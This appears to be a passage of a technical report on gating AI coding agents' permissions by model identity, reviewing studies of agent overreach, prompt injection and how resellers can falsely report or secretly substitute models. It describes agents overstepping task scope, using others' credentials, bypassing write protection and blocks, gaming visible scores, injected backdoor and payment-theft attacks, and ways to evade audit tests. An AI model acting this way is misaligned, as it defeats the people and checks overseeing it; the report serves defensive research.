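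The type of task made a larger difference than the model. Ji and colleagues found that agents went beyond the authorized scope in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that changed one contained object, such as a file or a stored build. The rate rose to 60% for deployment and traffic control, and to 77% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many systems. Warning the agents that a mistake would have far-reaching effects barely changed whether they acted. The firm's exception for Model A covers deployments, one of the types of work on which these agents did worst.

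In other tests, the harness mattered a great deal. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on harmless coding tasks that offered chances to overstep, such as a file of production passwords within reach. The table gives the percentage of each pairing's 500 runs in which the agent did something outside its task.

| Harness | GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniMax-M2 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-5 |
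|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.4 | 23.2 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 8.0 |
| Codex CLI | 6.4 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 25.8 | 23.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.8 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| OpenHands | 22.6 | 33.0 | 42.8 | 25.2 | 57.2 |

The harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation, the model for 21%, and combinations of the two for the remaining 23%. GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate in every harness, so a rule favouring it would have worked in all four. GLM-5 had the second-lowest rate in Claude Code but by far the highest in OpenHands. An administrator who trusted GLM-5 in OpenHands because of its results in Claude Code would have made a serious mistake.

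These percentages do not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The software steered later runs towards scenarios that had already caused trouble, and it counted any unrequested addition or deletion of a file, including some that a user would accept. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark by largely the same researchers, found that Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. *SNARE* found 19.6% and 42.8%, which moved OpenHands from the safest harness to the most dangerous. The researchers say the steering and the broader count of file changes are likely causes of the change.

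In *Overeager Coding Agents*, the wording of the task affected results about as much as the choice of model. The largest gap between models in the same harness was 15.9 percentage points. In a smaller paired test, removing a statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, so a firm choosing between models should test them on the same tasks, in its own harness and with its own instructions.

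Even within one test, "overreach" may be too broad a category. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with each of three models and gave each model three kinds of opportunity to overstep. Every model was worst at something different:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's credentials after its own had failed, though no model did so in more than 6 sessions.
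- Kimi K3 changed files in 31 sessions when the user had only asked questions, about twice as often as DeepSeek. Some of these changes affected only comments or documentation.
- GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around write protection on a file, but all three models did so in between 87 and 94 sessions.

The researchers then added a rule to the project's instructions that forbade changing read-only files. Terra and DeepSeek stopped changing them completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. This may be the study's most useful difference for someone setting permissions, since it shows which models a written instruction can restrain and which need a block enforced in code. The sample is small, and another DeepSeek model played the user and judged the results. Lim and Neo also reached Kimi and Terra through a reseller without fixing which provider served each request, so the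 results depend partly on the reseller's labels.

### When the safer model can do more harm

OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection* tells users to run the latest, best-tier model for any agent that can use tools or reach files and networks, and to keep older, weaker and smaller models away from tools and untrusted inboxes. It advises anyone who must use a smaller model to give it read-only tools, a strong sandbox and little access to files. It says a small model is usually fine for a chat assistant with trusted input and no tools. OpenClaw's example configuration doesn't follow this advice, because it lets a small open model run commands if no entry names that model.

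The advice rests on the public competition, where the larger Claude 4.5 models were more resistant to hijacking. It is reasonable for choosing within a family, but capability and resistance are only weakly correlated across families, so a firm can't assume that the more capable of two vendors' models is safer. A model that is harder to hijack may still do far more damage when it does go wrong, because it can find credentials, combine commands and work around obstacles that would stop a weaker model. In one run in the study by Lim and Neo, Kimi K3 tried six ways to get past a block.

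Chen, Lau and colleagues, in *Chasing the Public Score*, found a related pattern on 34 machine-learning tasks in which users pressed the agent to raise a visible score. Stronger coding agents more often took shortcuts that raised the score without improving the hidden result, with exploitation rates of 97.1% for GPT-5.4 and 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some safety plans accordingly become stricter as models become more capable. Wei and Xiong cite a Google DeepMind roadmap that treats possibly misaligned agents as insider threats and strengthens detection and response as the agents become more capable. OpenClaw's advice, by contrast, would give more capable models more tools.

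Both positions can make sense because a model's expected harm per deployment is the chance that it causes harm multiplied by the average damage when it does. Suppose Model A causes harm once in 1,000 deployments and does $2 million of damage each time, while Model B causes harm once in 50 and does $50,000. The expected harm is $2,000 per deployment for A and $1,000 for B, so A is more dangerous to leave unsupervised even though it fails less often. These numbers are invented, because attack success rates measure only the chance of harm and nobody has published good estimates of the average damage for real models.

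### The case for limits that ignore the model

The main objection to model-based permissions is that a firm should not need to know how models differ. If code limits what the agent can do by task, data and action, the limits hold whichever model is acting, even one that an attacker has hijacked. Wei and Xiong take this view and argue that safety should depend on authorization rather than on the model's alignment. For each task, their scheme lists what the agent may read, whom it may tell, what it may change and how much it may spend, without naming the model.

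Microsoft runs a similar system for its cloud networks. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) describes more than 20 agents that can read data from core systems but cannot change them. To make a change, an agent hands the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. No agent can earn an exemption, however good its history. In eight months the system recorded no unauthorized changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges.

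The count of unauthorized changes is strong evidence that the limits held, and such limits avoid every problem with labels and substitution. The count is weaker evidence that the agents did no harm, because it leaves out bad choices among authorized changes, such as starting the wrong playbook. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules match patterns in the inputs and cannot express every restriction that depends on meaning.

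*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a refund. Alice asks her agent to return $1,500 to Bob. While checking her transactions, the agent reads a note in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to send her the money instead. A rule that allows transfers up to $1,500 permits both payments. A stricter rule that names Bob as the only recipient for this task, as Wei and Xiong would recommend, would stop the theft.

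This approach suits payments because the amount and the recipient capture most of what could go wrong. It does not suit code, because even if a rule confines the firm's agent to one repository, a correct fix and a hidden security hole may both be edits to the same file. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions of this kind. One attack got a bug-fixing agent to add a back door, and another got an email assistant to mark an urgent contract deadline as read. Many of these actions would pass a limit based on the tool alone, so the models in that competition differed largely in a risk that such limits do not remove.

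Ma and colleagues try to close the gap by having a language model answer five set questions about each tool call, such as whether the user's request justifies the recipient. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. No malicious call got through in their tests with two open models, though the attacks followed five standard templates and did not adapt to the defence. The choice of model still matters, because wrong answers can lead the rules to a wrong decision.

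### Choosing among bounded permissions

The two approaches work at different points and can be combined. Let B(t) be the actions that code permits for task t, whichever model is acting. Within that set, let P(m, t) be the actions that model m may take without approval:

P(m, t) ⊆ B(t)

The gate refuses any action outside B(t) and sends any action that is in B(t) but not in P(m, t) to a person. The model's name therefore affects only how closely someone supervises a permitted action.

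For the firm, B(t) might allow a deployment only if the code has passed its tests, goes to a small share of customers at first, and can be undone automatically. Suppose these limits cap the damage from any deployment at $20,000. With the failure rates from the earlier example, the expected harm falls to at most $20 for Model A and $400 for Model B. Model A is now the better choice for deploying code unattended, because its ability to do more damage no longer counts against it. When the limits make the possible damage similar for every model, the firm can reasonably choose between models by how often they fail.

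An engineer would still have to approve Model B's deployments, but this protects the firm less than it might expect. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the rate fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, a firm that distrusts Model B would probably do better to let it deploy only to a test site than to rely on an engineer to approve every release.

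The limits also reduce the loss when the gate misidentifies a model. If it mistakes Model B for Model A, a bad deployment can cost no more than $20,000. Without the cap, the loss would depend on which model was acting.

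## How a model's identity is stated and how it is faked

Limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm from mistaking one model for another, but a gate that grants permissions by model must still identify which model made each call. It usually does so by reading a name. The name can come from several places, and how reliable it is depends on who writes it and who can change it before the gate reads it.

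### Where the gate finds a name

| Source of the name | Who writes it | Who else could change it | What a valid signature would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration string | An administrator or user at the firm | Anyone who can edit the settings | Who approved the setting |
| Model field in an API response | The server that answers | Any reseller that passes the reply on | Which key holder put the name in the reply |
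| Deployment name on a cloud | The cloud customer | Anyone who can manage the customer's deployments | Which account holder chose the name |
| Client details sent to a tool server | The harness | Anyone who modifies the harness | Which client connected |
| Published agent description | The agent's operator | Whoever controls the site that hosts it | Who published the description |
| Claims in an identity token | The token's issuer | Anyone who can change the issuer's records | That the issuer made the claim |
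| The model's own answer | The model | Whoever writes the system prompt or relays the reply | Which key holder sent the text |

A gate inside the harness, such as OpenClaw's, normally reads the configured model name. The firm doesn't have to trust any outsider for this, but the name records only which model the firm requested and contains no information from the server that answered.

Many model APIs also return a model name with each reply. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an audit of companies that resell access to models, treats this name as the server's claim, not independent verification. Comparing it with the requested name can still catch honest mistakes. If the firm requests Model A and the reply names Model B, the gate should treat the call as coming from an unknown model. The comparison has to allow for variants of the same name. One reseller in the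 audit returned a dated version name in 101 of 185 replies to requests for the same model and an undated name in the rest.

Some clouds let the customer make up the name used in requests. Microsoft Foundry, for example, sends each request to a deployment that the customer has named. A deployment named "model-a-v2" could run Model B, either from the start or after somebody edits it, and the customer's requests would look the same whichever model it ran.

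The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tool servers. When a client connects, it sends the server its software's name and version. These identify the harness, which may run many models. If the firm's deployment tool is behind an MCP server, the server can't determine from these details whether the exception for Model A version 2 applies. The harness has to apply the rule itself, or the firm has to add its own field for the model, whose value the server must accept without verification.

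Agents that work with other companies' agents often publish a description of themselves. In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced, this description is called an agent card and lists the agent's name, skills and the organization that provides it. That organization may be unrelated to the company that runs the model. The operator can mention the model in the card's text, but can also change the model later without updating the card.

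OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect standard, defines identity token claims for an agent's provider and model. The issuer's signature makes these claims look more authoritative, but the issuer usually has to take the model's name from whoever registered the agent. If the harness switches to a backup model after the issuer signs the token, the token still names the original model and the signature is still valid.

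### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets anyone with the matching public key check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. If the message is "Model A version 2 produced this reply", a valid signature proves that the key holder signed that statement. The statement could still be false, because the signature doesn't prove that the key holder knew which weights ran or reported them honestly.

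In an encrypted connection, the server's certificate shows whose server the firm has reached. If the firm connects directly to the provider, the model name in the reply is the provider's own statement. If it connects to a reseller, the certificate identifies only the reseller, which decrypts the request and can change both the request and the reply.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated a group of organizations whose agents send one another requests. Each agent has a private key and a certificate. In one of their 14 attacks, they replaced an agent's approved model with GPT-3.5 Turbo but kept its credentials. Checks on keys and certificates stopped none of the attempts, and the new model did the work normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the change either. Once the system also compared the running model with an approved record, it stopped every attempt.

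That perfect score is weak evidence about real deployments, because the comparison ran in the same program as the agents and no untrusted machine had to report the model. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released for practical use, the agent's host machine reports what is running. They acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify this report, a problem that hardware-based attestation is meant to solve.

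A provider could also sign its replies so the firm could detect changes made by a reseller. For a permission gate, the signature would have to cover the model's name, the request and the tool call together. If it covered only the name, someone could attach a genuine signed name to a tool call the model never made.

### Names in Claude Code

In Claude Code, how a model is named depends on where it runs. Anthropic's API takes a model ID such as `claude-opus-5-5`. Amazon Bedrock takes the identifier of an inference profile, a resource that routes requests to a model, and Microsoft Foundry takes a deployment name.

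An alias can also refer to different models on different services at the same time. According to Anthropic, `sonnet` currently means Sonnet 5.5 on its own API and Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock. Sonnet 4.5 cannot use auto mode on any service, so the same setting can make auto mode available to one employee and not to another. If a firm tested `sonnet` on Anthropic's API and then granted a permission to that alias, the permission would also apply to the older Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock.

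Some Claude Code features depend on identifying which model a cloud's ID refers to. One is automatic fallback, which re-runs a request on another model after a safety classifier flags it. On the major clouds, Claude Code recognizes a Fable model in any of three ways: the ID contains `claude-fable-5`, the ID matches a value the user has set for Fable, or an administrator has mapped the model to that ID in the `modelOverrides` setting. Anthropic describes these methods for fallback, not for permissions. They would be weak evidence for granting a permission, because on Foundry a customer could put `claude-fable-5` in the name of any deployment.

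`modelOverrides` does affect the `availableModels` allowlist, which the firm might rely on. The allowlist checks the Anthropic model ID, not the value that the ID maps to. If an administrator maps Opus 4.7 to a Bedrock profile, an allowlist entry for `opus` still matches, whatever model the profile leads to. Anyone who can edit the mapping can therefore change what the allowlist permits in practice. Claude Code limits this risk when an organization sets the allowlist centrally. In that case, if a user passes an Anthropic ID at launch or in an environment variable, Claude Code ignores mappings from user and project settings.

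Changing the server's address can change which model answers. The variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sends Claude Code's requests to another server, such as a company gateway that manages keys and spending. Anthropic notes that the variable "changes where requests are sent, not which model answers them". The variable itself doesn't select a model, but the server at the new address can pass the request to any model. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* explains that Claude Code treats such a gateway as the Claude API and cannot detect where it forwards requests. The configured name can stay `claude-opus-5-5` even if a different model answers.

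With this kind of gateway, Claude Code also assumes that an unrecognized model name refers to a current Claude model when it decides which features to request. This is reasonable for features, because a server can return an error if it doesn't support one. Using the same default for permissions would be a mistake, because an unknown model would get as much trust as the newest known one. A rule for Model A version 2 should therefore specify the server's address as well as the model's name, and the firm should control changes to the address as strictly as changes to the model.

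### Honest errors

A false name may result from a mistake, a seller's wish to save money, or an attack. Many mistakes are configuration errors, such as a deployment that points to the wrong model or a harness that switches to a backup without labeling the backup's replies. The firm can find these errors by comparing its records with the provider's. Asking the model is less reliable, because models often can't identify themselves correctly.

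*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) listed wrong answers about a model's own name as one of six kinds of "identity confusion". *Just Ask* (2026), a study mainly about extracting hidden instructions, found that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one wrong developer.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to provoke false identity claims in 16 models. They hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up as many as three times if the model avoided answering. Each model had 90 or 120 conversations, depending on whether it could read images. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and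 K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus.

These rates overstate how often a model would give a wrong answer to a plain question. Krishna and Jain expected models to do adequately if asked directly, and designed their prompts to avoid that. They also accessed the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, and relied on its labels. They suggest, without direct support from their data, that models pick up false identities when developers train them on another model's output, and that newer versions may have had more training about their own identity.

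Getting the expected name from a model is not much better evidence of its identity. Harnesses often state the model's name in the system prompt, and a reseller can put a false one there. Let *a* be the probability that Model A gives its own name when asked, and *b* the probability that a substitute gives Model A's name. The answer "Model A" multiplies the odds that Model A is running by *a*/*b*. If a reseller instructs the substitute to call itself Model A, *b* is close to *a* and the factor is close to 1. The answer is then almost no evidence of which model is running, so a permission gate should not use it.

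### Cost-cutting by resellers

Resellers have a financial incentive to silently substitute one model for another, because they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) identifies this incentive and describes a method for auditing resellers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs". These services sell access to well-known models, including in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers, 15 of them run by individuals without a verifiable identity.

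Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three services and compared the replies with statistical fingerprints of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies did not match the advertised model. At two services, replies sold as GPT-5 looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of these services charged GPT-5's full official price. On servers whose models the researchers knew, the same method raised a false alarm 3% of the time. At that rate, they would expect fewer than one false alarm if all 24 cases had used the advertised model.

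Two of the mismatches don't look like cost-cutting, though, because the fingerprint matched a larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would have little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer had bought, so these may be errors in the method or in the reseller's routing. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch does not prove which model answered or what the seller intended.

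A matching fingerprint did not guarantee the same performance either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, yet it scored about 37% on a test of medical questions, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model but turned its reasoning off or sharply down. If so, the name was correct, and a rule based on it would have applied despite the much lower accuracy.

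In a more recent audit, published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked 25 questions per model, five times each, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the price groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. The largest gap was for Opus 5, where one reseller's answers were 41% correct and the official API's were 100% correct.

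The model names returned with the replies mostly matched those in the requests. If substitution caused the differences, a permission gate that checked the returned name would have missed most of them.

But substitution is only one possible cause. A reseller may add its own instructions, change the reasoning settings or return stored answers. In an early trial, removing an instruction about refusals coincided with a rise in one Opus 5 score from 6 out of 40 to 20 out of 40. Another reseller reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request than the official API, which is consistent with long added instructions for a coding agent. These changes matter to a firm even if the weights are right, because it gathered Model A's track record without them.

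Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six resellers differed from the official API in both tests, three only in the first, and two only in the second. One of those last two resellers charged the official price for GPT-6 Astra. Some of its replies stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others answered the same question correctly. The reseller may have sent some requests to an older model. A firm that checked the model only at the start of a session could therefore trust a later call from a different model.

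Neither audit is evidence that the major clouds substitute models. Zhang and colleagues excluded documented channels such as Azure OpenAI. In the later audit, eight of the ten resellers that charged at least the official price showed no difference in the first round. If a model is to have permission to deploy without approval, the firm should buy access to it directly from the developer or a documented cloud partner. It should treat calls through any other reseller as coming from an unknown model.

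### Attacks that use a trusted name

A reseller that substitutes models to save money has to do it often, which gives an auditor a pattern to look for. An attacker who wants one unreviewed deployment may need to falsify only one call, and could pass every earlier check by supplying the real model the rest of the time. A dishonest reseller may also recognize likely audit questions and send those to the genuine model, as Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*

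The attacker may be able to insert tool calls without replacing the model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey in which nine of 428 routers (services that forward requests to models) inserted malicious tool calls into replies. No model requested those calls, but a gate would attribute them to whatever model the reply named. If the reply named Model A version 2, the firm's exception would apply to calls that an outsider had written.

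Wu and colleagues looked for malicious additions in 3,332 replies and confirmed none. Their requests were harmless and contained no passwords or long conversations, so they may not have triggered an attack that activates only when a request contains something valuable. In the first round, four resellers returned 30 tool calls for Opus 5 after the researchers had switched tools off, and 24 of these came from one reseller. The tool did nothing, and the researchers could not tell whether the reseller or the model had caused the calls. No such calls occurred in the second round. A harness should refuse any call to a tool it has disabled, whichever model appears to have made it.

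Firms that download open models face a different attack. Public repositories such as Hugging Face identify a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. If an author deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same account name and upload different weights under the old path. Software that uses that path will then download the new owner's files.

In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this attack, which they called model namespace reuse. They found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and in thousands of open-source projects. After registering such names and uploading their own models, they could run their own code in the environments where the clouds deployed those models. If a company's permission rule trusts the old path, it would also give the attacker's model access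 to the company's tools.

The original author in such a case may only have closed an account. The path is a weak identifier because it points to whoever holds the account now. A firm can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the weights, or by requesting a revision by its hash. The hash shows that the files are the ones the firm chose, but not that they were safe at the time.

### What standards require

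Current work on agent identity makes it possible to name a model but generally does not require it. OIDC-A defines claims for an agent's provider, model, capabilities and trust level. Nguyen and Husain left such descriptive claims out of their certificates because none of their checks would use them. A model-based permission check would use the model claim, but it would also need evidence that the claim is true.

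The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE that is developing tokens to identify a workload, meaning a running piece of software. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token carries signed statements about the state of a device or program. Neither format has a mandatory field for an AI model. Nguyen and Husain's released software uses both to record an agent's approved model, tools and system prompt, and to report what the agent is running now. Even there, the record is optional, and the receiver checks the model only if the token includes it. The draft mentioned earlier would go further, if the IETF adopted it, by tying an agent's identity to an attestation of its model and policy.

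NIST also has not settled what information an agent's identity should include. It asked the public for input in a February 2026 concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, which did not require the model's name.

On 15 October 2026, Nguyen and Husain checked several open-source tools for managing agents and found no way for one organization to verify which model another organization's agent was running. If a partner's agent asks the firm to deploy code and identifies its model as Model A version 2, the firm can't verify that, so the request should require an engineer's approval.

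## Testing from the outside which model is answering

Models differ in how they write and which tools they choose, so a firm that cannot trust the model name in a reply can examine the model's outputs instead. An auditor can collect outputs from an endpoint (an address that serves one model) and compare them with outputs known to come from Model A version 2.

An auditor has to compare many answers at once, as a statistical test does, because a model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Answers from the same model can differ even with the randomness turned off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services running two small open models, and the outputs never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines. They attribute this to differences in hardware and software.

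Let P be the distribution of the reference model's answers to a set of prompts, and Q the distribution of the endpoint's answers. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: P = Q  
H₁: P ≠ Q

The auditor measures how far apart the two sets of answers are and rejects H₀ if the distance is too large to be chance. The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting H₀ when it is true, and the auditor sets it in advance, often at 5%. The test's power is the probability of rejecting H₀ when the distributions differ. If the power is low, a pass means little because the test passes almost every endpoint.

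The auditor also needs a trustworthy reference. For an open model, that can be a copy of the published weights. For a closed model, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks resellers against the developer's official API. The official API itself can then be checked only against its own earlier answers.

### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test that later work still uses as a baseline. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token:

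k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

Let y and y′ be two answers from the reference model, and w and w′ two answers from the endpoint. With E standing for the average over many such pairs, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(y, w)]

Suppose that, on average, two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions, two endpoint answers agree at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the reference and the endpoint ran the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

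To estimate the noise, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups, and compute the distance again, repeating this a thousand times. The p-value is the share of splits that gave a distance at least as large as the original distance. The auditor rejects H₀ if the p-value is below the chosen false-alarm rate.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a scrap of Wikipedia text to continue, and collected 250 answers from each of the two models being compared, an average of ten per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against copies of open models that had been quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It almost always told different models apart, but close relatives were harder to separate, with a power of 76% for Llama 3 8B against Llama 3.1 8B.

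A test of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 flagged 11, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as Llama 3 8B differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

As with the reseller audits, a flag does not prove that the provider substituted another model. Gao and colleagues allowed for harmless differences in numerical precision by flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights. Later work shows that endpoints serving the advertised model vary in many other ways.

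### When a provider tries to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. One simple tactic is to send only some requests to the substitute model. To simulate this, they mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. Quantized copies are hard to detect because they behave much like the originals, but mixing weakens any test that averages over a batch, because the genuine answers dilute the evidence from the others.

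The other methods they tried had different weaknesses.

| Method | How it fails |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognize a model's writing | It separated quantized copies from the originals about 50% of the time, the same as guessing |
| Asking the model who it is | A quantized copy gives the same name as the original |
| Scores on public benchmarks | A quantized Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original |
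| Comparing log probabilities | The provider can decline to return them |

A log probability is the logarithm of the chance the model assigned to a token. It carries much more information than the token alone, and Cai and colleagues considered it the strongest signal available to software. But in March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon Bedrock returned log probabilities. Comparing them with a reference also requires a copy of the weights, which an auditor doesn't have for a closed model.

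A dishonest provider may recognize audit questions and send them to the genuine model, so an auditor should keep the prompts private, change them often and make them look like ordinary work.

### Honest variation and partial substitution

Honest providers can also fail these tests. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five open models fixed and changed only the system prompt. A system prompt of one blank space made the MMD test flag three of the five. Across three system prompts, the test raised 10 false alarms in 15 trials. Such additions seem to be common. Wang and colleagues found that token counts at 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints they checked did not match the model's official prompt format.

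Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, an October paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, build this variation into the null hypothesis. They treat an endpoint as honest if its answers could have come from the claimed model under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. These differ in default system prompt, numerical precision, penalties for repetition and temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The audit has three steps:

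1. **Score each answer.** The auditor runs the claimed model's weights over the answer to see how surprising each token is. The score is z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ², where sₜ is the surprise at token t (its negative log probability), Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance.
2. **Adjust the temperature.** The auditor recomputes the scores at many temperatures and keeps the one at which they add up to nearly zero. This removes most differences that affect the whole batch, as honest settings tend to.
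3. **Count the outliers.** The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the endpoint if there are more than the honest configurations would plausibly produce.

Changing the settings makes all the answers slightly more or less surprising, while substituting another model adds a few answers that stay surprising at any temperature. Averaging would dilute the evidence from those few answers, but counting outliers preserves it.

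Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of these endpoints. The researchers simulated partial substitution by mixing answers from the claimed model with answers from six cheaper ones. The table shows how often the audit detected the mixture when requests used default settings and allowed long answers.

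| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests | 25%, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
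| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This is a large improvement on earlier tests. One of these, a rank-based test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, checks where each of the endpoint's answers would rank among about 100 answers from the reference model. Mei and colleagues recalibrated this test and the MMD test to tolerate the same honest settings, but on short answers neither ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. A separate check, using a version of the MMD test closer to its original design, also detected no substitution, even at 25%.

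The most worrying results for a permission rule are those for Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. Substituting it is like serving version 1 when a rule grants permissions to "Model A, version 2". The audit often detected this substitution when a third party hosted the older release, but almost never when the developer hosted it. Serving settings can apparently hide a substitution as well as cause a false alarm.

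One of these audits costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. But it requires the claimed model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

### Fingerprinting with chosen prompts

The auditor can also choose prompts on which models are known to differ. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. Their method, IRIS, identified the model from 17 candidates with 68% accuracy after one request for eight digits, and with 98% accuracy after 32 requests.

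Before an audit starts, IRIS also estimates how many requests it will need. In a test of mixtures with 80 requests each, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That figure covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs, many of them close relatives, were too similar for the method to separate reliably.

Wang and colleagues tell models apart by their tool choices, which suits agents because some services return a tool call with little or no text. They offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event, and record which one it picks. With 20 such situations and 50 requests for each, the method separated all 630 pairs of 36 open models. It also separated all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models. In 15 trials with changes to the system prompt, the method raised one false alarm, compared with ten for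 the MMD test.

The method did much worse on mixtures of models. When half the requests went to GPT-4o and half to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the endpoint passed as GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the endpoint passed even when the cheaper model answered 60% of the requests. So a method that separates two models perfectly can still miss a provider that switches between them.

Fingerprints can also be forged. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices. The copy passed the fingerprint test in situations it had trained on but failed in new ones, which is another reason to keep test prompts private. A provider could also recognize a request for random digits as a test more easily than an ordinary task with tools, and treat it differently.

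### Watching for change over time

Once an endpoint has passed an identity test, the firm can check whether its behavior has changed since then. This check can be very cheap, and it doesn't require a copy of the weights because the firm compares the endpoint's new answers with its earlier ones.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token with its log probabilities. These vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over two periods. In experiments, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. They tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers. The test requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach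 on OpenRouter returned.

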